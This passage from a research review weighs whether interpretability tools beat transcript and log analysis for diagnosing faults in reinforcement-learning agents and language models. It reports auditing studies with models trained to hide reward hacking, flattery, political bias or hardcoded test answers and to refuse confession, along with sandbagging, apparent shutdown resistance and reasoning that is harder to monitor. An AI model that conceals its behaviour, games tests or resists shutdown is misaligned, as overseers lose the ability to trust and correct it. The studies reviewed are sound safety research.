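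Comparing a suspect agent with a correctly trained one shows whether a suspicious sign also appears in healthy agents. In the Space Invaders study, the motionless ship was a useful clue because the researchers also had images from a normal agent, in which the ship moved. Ideally the two agents differ only in the suspected fault, but a developer who is still searching for a bug can't be sure of having a correct program. They may have to compare against a trusted implementation, or against their own program trained on an easier version of the task that it can learn. Both the faulty and the healthy agents need to be trained with several seeds. With five of each, the sign would be stronger in every faulty agent than in every healthy one by chance only once in 252 times.

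**Held-out predictions** guard against explanations that fit only the cases that inspired them. Before looking at new data, the developer writes down what the explanation implies and what result would refute it. For the Breakout agent, the developer might predict that it sends the ball towards a tunnel wherever the tunnel appears. The developer then tests this on screens that weren't used to form the explanation, and compares the results with those of a simple alternative, such as "the agent favours the right-hand side".

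Interventions test whether the agent uses what the analysis found. Where the game allows it, moving the ball itself is safer than painting over pixels, because the agent then sees a screen that could occur in play. Edits to activations need to be compared with random edits of the same size, and it helps to strengthen the feature as well as weaken it. If neither edit changes the agent's behaviour, the developer can look for other units that become more active after the edit and remove those too.

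## Has looking inside beaten cheaper methods in a fair test?

A diagnosis can pass all of these controls and still be a waste of effort if the developer could have reached it sooner from transcripts, reward logs or training data. In a fair test, researchers plant a known fault, give some investigators the network's internals and others only evidence of this simpler kind, and compare how often each group finds the fault. Researchers have run tests like this on language models, and the methods that don't use internals have mostly done better. There is much less evidence for agents that play games or control robots.

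### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model trained to conceal its tendency towards reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, the models' outputs alone weren't enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

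Four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and when a team succeeds with several tools, its success doesn't show which one it needed. AI agents can play the same game repeatedly because each run starts afresh, whereas people know the answer after playing once. One agent in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

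Sheshadri and colleagues used AI investigators for a much larger comparison. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The researchers trained the behaviour into each version using either example conversations or fictional documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

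The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 13 set-ups, each run 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| Extra tool | How it works | Runs that found the behaviour |
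|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model has to continue a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds an "honest" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

Of the tools in this table, only honesty steering uses the network's internals. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling succeeded only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the investigator wrote its own prompts, all three scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

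Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use activations: honesty steering, steering towards confession, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer's activations would produce if they went straight to the output. The tools' average effect, compared with chat alone, depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average change with the five tools |
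|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor average. It often made models report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. The published figures imply that the other four tools were about 3 points better than chat alone, far less than the 16 to 23 points gained with the best tools that don't use model internals.

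A sparse autoencoder did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which found features for AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the results may be worse on a new model.

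Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped to find this. User sampling, which has the model write the user's side of the conversation, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

The comparison was not entirely even. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens analysed activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger the hidden behaviour, while the helper model could write prompts to test whatever the investigator currently suspected. The 25,000-token limit also didn't count the tools' output, so the tools didn't all have the same budget.

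The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and didn't use it. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hardcoded answers. The investigator also misread evidence from outside the network. Summaries of another auditing program's conversations directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. A more capable investigator might make better use of either kind of evidence.

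On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, where it found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs, probably because the models could write text like their training documents.

Two results are more favourable to looking inside. In the benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, investigators with written explanations of activations did better than the comparison investigators on a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than prompting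 methods did.

Minder's result is especially relevant to debugging because it concerns where a behaviour came from. In AuditBench, investigators only had to say what the model did, which a developer usually knows already. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow subject changes a small and unusually readable part of the network. A behaviour that develops gradually over a long run of reinforcement learning may leave less obvious traces.

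### Buttons that don't exist

AI agents that use websites sometimes try to click a search box that the page doesn't have. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied several interpretability methods to this failure. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of available actions. Over 300 tasks, it took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which weren't on the list.

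A probe applied to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted these invented actions with an AUC of 0.80. At best, steering the activations along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent invents actions. If 326 of 1,000 actions were invented, steering would correct about 277 of them and spoil about 47 of the valid ones, leaving about 96 errors. If only 50 were invented, it would correct about 43 and spoil about 67. At these rates, steering reduces errors only if the agent invents more than about 7.6% of its actions.

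The steering also depended on the prompt's format. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from a data format called JSON to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and the steering lost much of its effect. The direction apparently reflected something about the format as well as the failure.

The researchers also tried to find the parts of the network responsible for the invented actions. They strengthened some components and weakened others, but the best combination from an extensive search corrected only 8.9% of those actions. Multiplying a single layer's output by ten could make a valid action invalid, but typically by garbling it, which was not the failure they wanted to explain. The model's natural mistakes were well-formed requests for things like "Search make, model, or keyword".

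They had similar trouble finding which part of the prompt was responsible. Scrambling the list of actions often made no difference if the agent had used the same page element earlier, because the agent could copy that element from its own history. They also tried removing the action the model had correctly chosen. The model invented a replacement in only 38% of cases, and by the next step the two runs were usually on different pages, so comparing their activations no longer isolated one change. A pre-trained sparse autoencoder mostly found features unrelated to the failure.

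An invented action is one that isn't on the list, so a short program, much simpler than the probe, can catch every case and make the model choose again. The probe's advantage is that it gives a warning before the model writes the action. Neither method explains what in training led the model to try to use a search box, although the words it invents, such as "Search" and "Find", suggest that it follows a habitual plan and ignores the page.

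### Reading an agent's plans

Some agents are designed so that people can read part of their reasoning. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, studied an agent that plans ahead in Tug of War, a strategy game they built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along one of two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. Before each wave of soldiers, the agent considers 20 of its own actions against 10 of the opponent's and predicts the result of each pair. It then looks one wave further, with 5 of its own actions and 3 of the opponent's, which gives up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 final situations. Learned networks predict and evaluate these situations, but each situation is a short list of facts, such as the health of every base, that a person can read without a probe.

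Five people who had developed the software or designed the agent spent about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games it had lost. They focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and on decisions where that estimate differed a lot between actions. In one prediction, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent had soldiers but no building that could produce them. The agent also predicted different numbers of soldiers in a lane where neither player had done anything.

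One flaw could have been a code error or a learned fault. The agent predicted that its base would have almost no health left, then kept planning as if the game would continue. The network should have predicted zero health, but Lam and colleagues note that the program building the tree could also have treated such a tiny amount as zero and stopped there. Reading the tree revealed the flaw but not whether to change the network or the program.

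Lam and colleagues then wrote a script to search for predictions that base health would rise, and found them shortly before the end in four of six lost games. Anyone who knew the rules could have written this check without looking at a tree, but Lam and colleagues got the idea from one. Their study had no comparison group, whereas AuditBench had one and RLExplorer's user study compared the tool with debugging by hand. They also didn't retrain the agent to find out whether correcting these predictions would help it win. The study is good evidence that experts can find flaws this way, but it doesn't show that they find them faster than they would with replays and logs.

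### Causes found without looking inside

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that the company traced by examining outputs and rewards. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. Later models used such words more, mostly in metaphors. When OpenAI split the responses by the user's chosen personality, "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

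If 10,000 responses contained 300 mentions, the 250 Nerdy responses would contain about 200 of them and the other 9,750 about 100. A Nerdy response would therefore have about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as a response from the rest.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the models' use of "goblin" and "gremlin". But the habit was growing from model to model, so OpenAI suspected training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward calculation apparently worked as written, so this was a setup fault.

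OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without those instructions. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, which suggests that the habit had spread. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Such data can include model outputs, so a later model can learn an earlier model's habit.

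OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Because it made both changes together, it's unclear how much the reward and the data each contributed. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause, so developers had to add an instruction not to mention goblins.

Examining activations would probably have added little here, because a developer can search for the word "goblin" and OpenAI had the reward for each output. The same method would be harder to apply to a fault that doesn't show up in particular words.

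In other cases, researchers can find a cause by changing the input. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda explained apparent resistance to shutdown in language models by changing the prompt. Researchers can't tell from the original transcript alone whether a model interfered because it had learned a goal of self-preservation or because its instructions were unclear. If the model stops interfering once its instructions clearly give shutdown priority, unclear instructions are the better explanation.

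It is even possible to measure something a model has learned without reading its activations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the model on fictional documents. In copy A's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. Copy B's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

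grader gap = (A's rate of list comprehensions) − (B's rate of list comprehensions).

If copy A uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and copy B 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. If the documents had only drawn attention to list comprehensions, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

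The gap grew during reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed small. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap was 86 points in an open model that other researchers had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

This method takes substantial compute because each comparison requires fine-tuning two copies of the model. But it tests whether the model's beliefs about a grader affect its behavior, which a feature's activity alone can't show.

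### The argument over practical value

Researchers who build interpretability tools have become more concerned with whether the tools are useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to trying to solve safety problems directly, using experiments to measure progress. Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which recommends testing methods on current models with tasks that stand in for important safety problems.

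Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A transcript may not reveal this.

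Lindsey's strongest reason for studying internals is that transcripts may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading transcripts will still take little effort, but researchers will learn less from it. A comparison on today's models could then underestimate how useful studying internals will become.

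AuditBench only partly supports this argument. On models trained on conversations, stronger training against confession removed most of the advantage of text completion and the other prompting tools. But the tools that use activations didn't make up for this loss, and on average they did slightly worse than chat alone.

Probes may also take little enough compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent comparison with a program that searches transcripts for the same hacks would be especially useful. A probe can direct a developer to the episode where the hack occurred, but the developer still has to find out why the reward encouraged it.

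Few interpretability findings have led to concrete improvements in performance, according to a 2026 paper by Orgad and colleagues that Aghzal and colleagues cite. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, warns that partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence and that interpretability can divert resources from other work. It lists when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem. But it also argues that safety measures based on behaviour don't hold up well against sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals.

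The two sides disagree more about which failures matter most than about what the tools can do. When the reward is faulty, the logs are complete and the symptom is easy to search for, a developer should start with the logs, as OpenAI did. Examining the model's internals is more useful when the behaviour leaves few traces in the output, or when the developer can't think of a likely cause, as with Claude's Russian answers to English questions.

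### The missing test

None of the studies described so far directly tests whether examining a model's internals can distinguish between causes of failure in reinforcement learning. Aghzal and colleagues write that no interpretability benchmarks exist for agents based on language models, and that such a benchmark would need an environment, recorded runs, and known answers for both the failure and its trigger. Planted bugs in image classifiers provide known answers, but these classifiers lack the training loop that lets one fault spread to everything else in reinforcement learning. The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues plan would include that loop, but it would score repairs to the program rather than the diagnosis.

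A direct test could use CoinRun, where training many agents is affordable, and compare four groups of agents:

| Group | What the researchers plant |
|---|---|
| Code error | The program pairs each reward with the wrong screen |
| Setup fault | The discount factor is too low for the length of the levels |
| Misleading levels | The coin is always next to the end wall |
| Healthy | Nothing |

Misleading levels are also a setup fault, but they should have their own group because they can cause goal misgeneralisation. The researchers would adjust the severity of each fault until the groups had similar scores on a common set of test levels, so that investigators couldn't identify the cause from the score alone. Each group would need several kinds of fault and many seeds, and the study would include healthy agents that happened to learn badly. Keeping every run would avoid the selection bias in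 Zhang and colleagues' study.

The researchers would then randomly assign investigators to three groups. The first would get the intended design, the code, the logs and recordings of play. The second would also get the weights, checkpoints and interpretability tools. The third would get only the design and the internals, to show how much investigators can learn from the network alone. All three would have the same limits on time and computing, and running the tools would count toward those limits. None of the faults would have been used to develop the tools.

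Investigators should give a probability for each cause, because a confident mistake can waste weeks. One suitable measure is the Brier score, Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability given to cause i, and oᵢ is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Giving each of the four causes 25% scores 0.75. Giving the true cause 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12, and giving a wrong cause 100% scores 2. The investigators would also propose a repair, and the researchers would apply it and retrain with several seeds.

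A fair test should include some pairs of agents trained by identical programs. For example, both programs might set the discount factor to 0.9, one because the developer mistyped 0.99 and the other because the design specifies 0.9. With the same seed, the two networks would be identical, so inspecting their activations could not distinguish the code error from the setup fault. An investigator would have to compare each program with its design. If people who had seen only the networks could tell which was which, the test would be leaking the answer in some other way.

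The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose investigators find the right cause 60% of the time with ordinary evidence and 75% of the time when they also have evidence from the model's internals. Each group would need about 150 independent diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hiring human experts for this would be expensive, but AI investigators could repeat the task, as they did in AuditBench. A smaller group of people could then check whether the tools help them in the same way.
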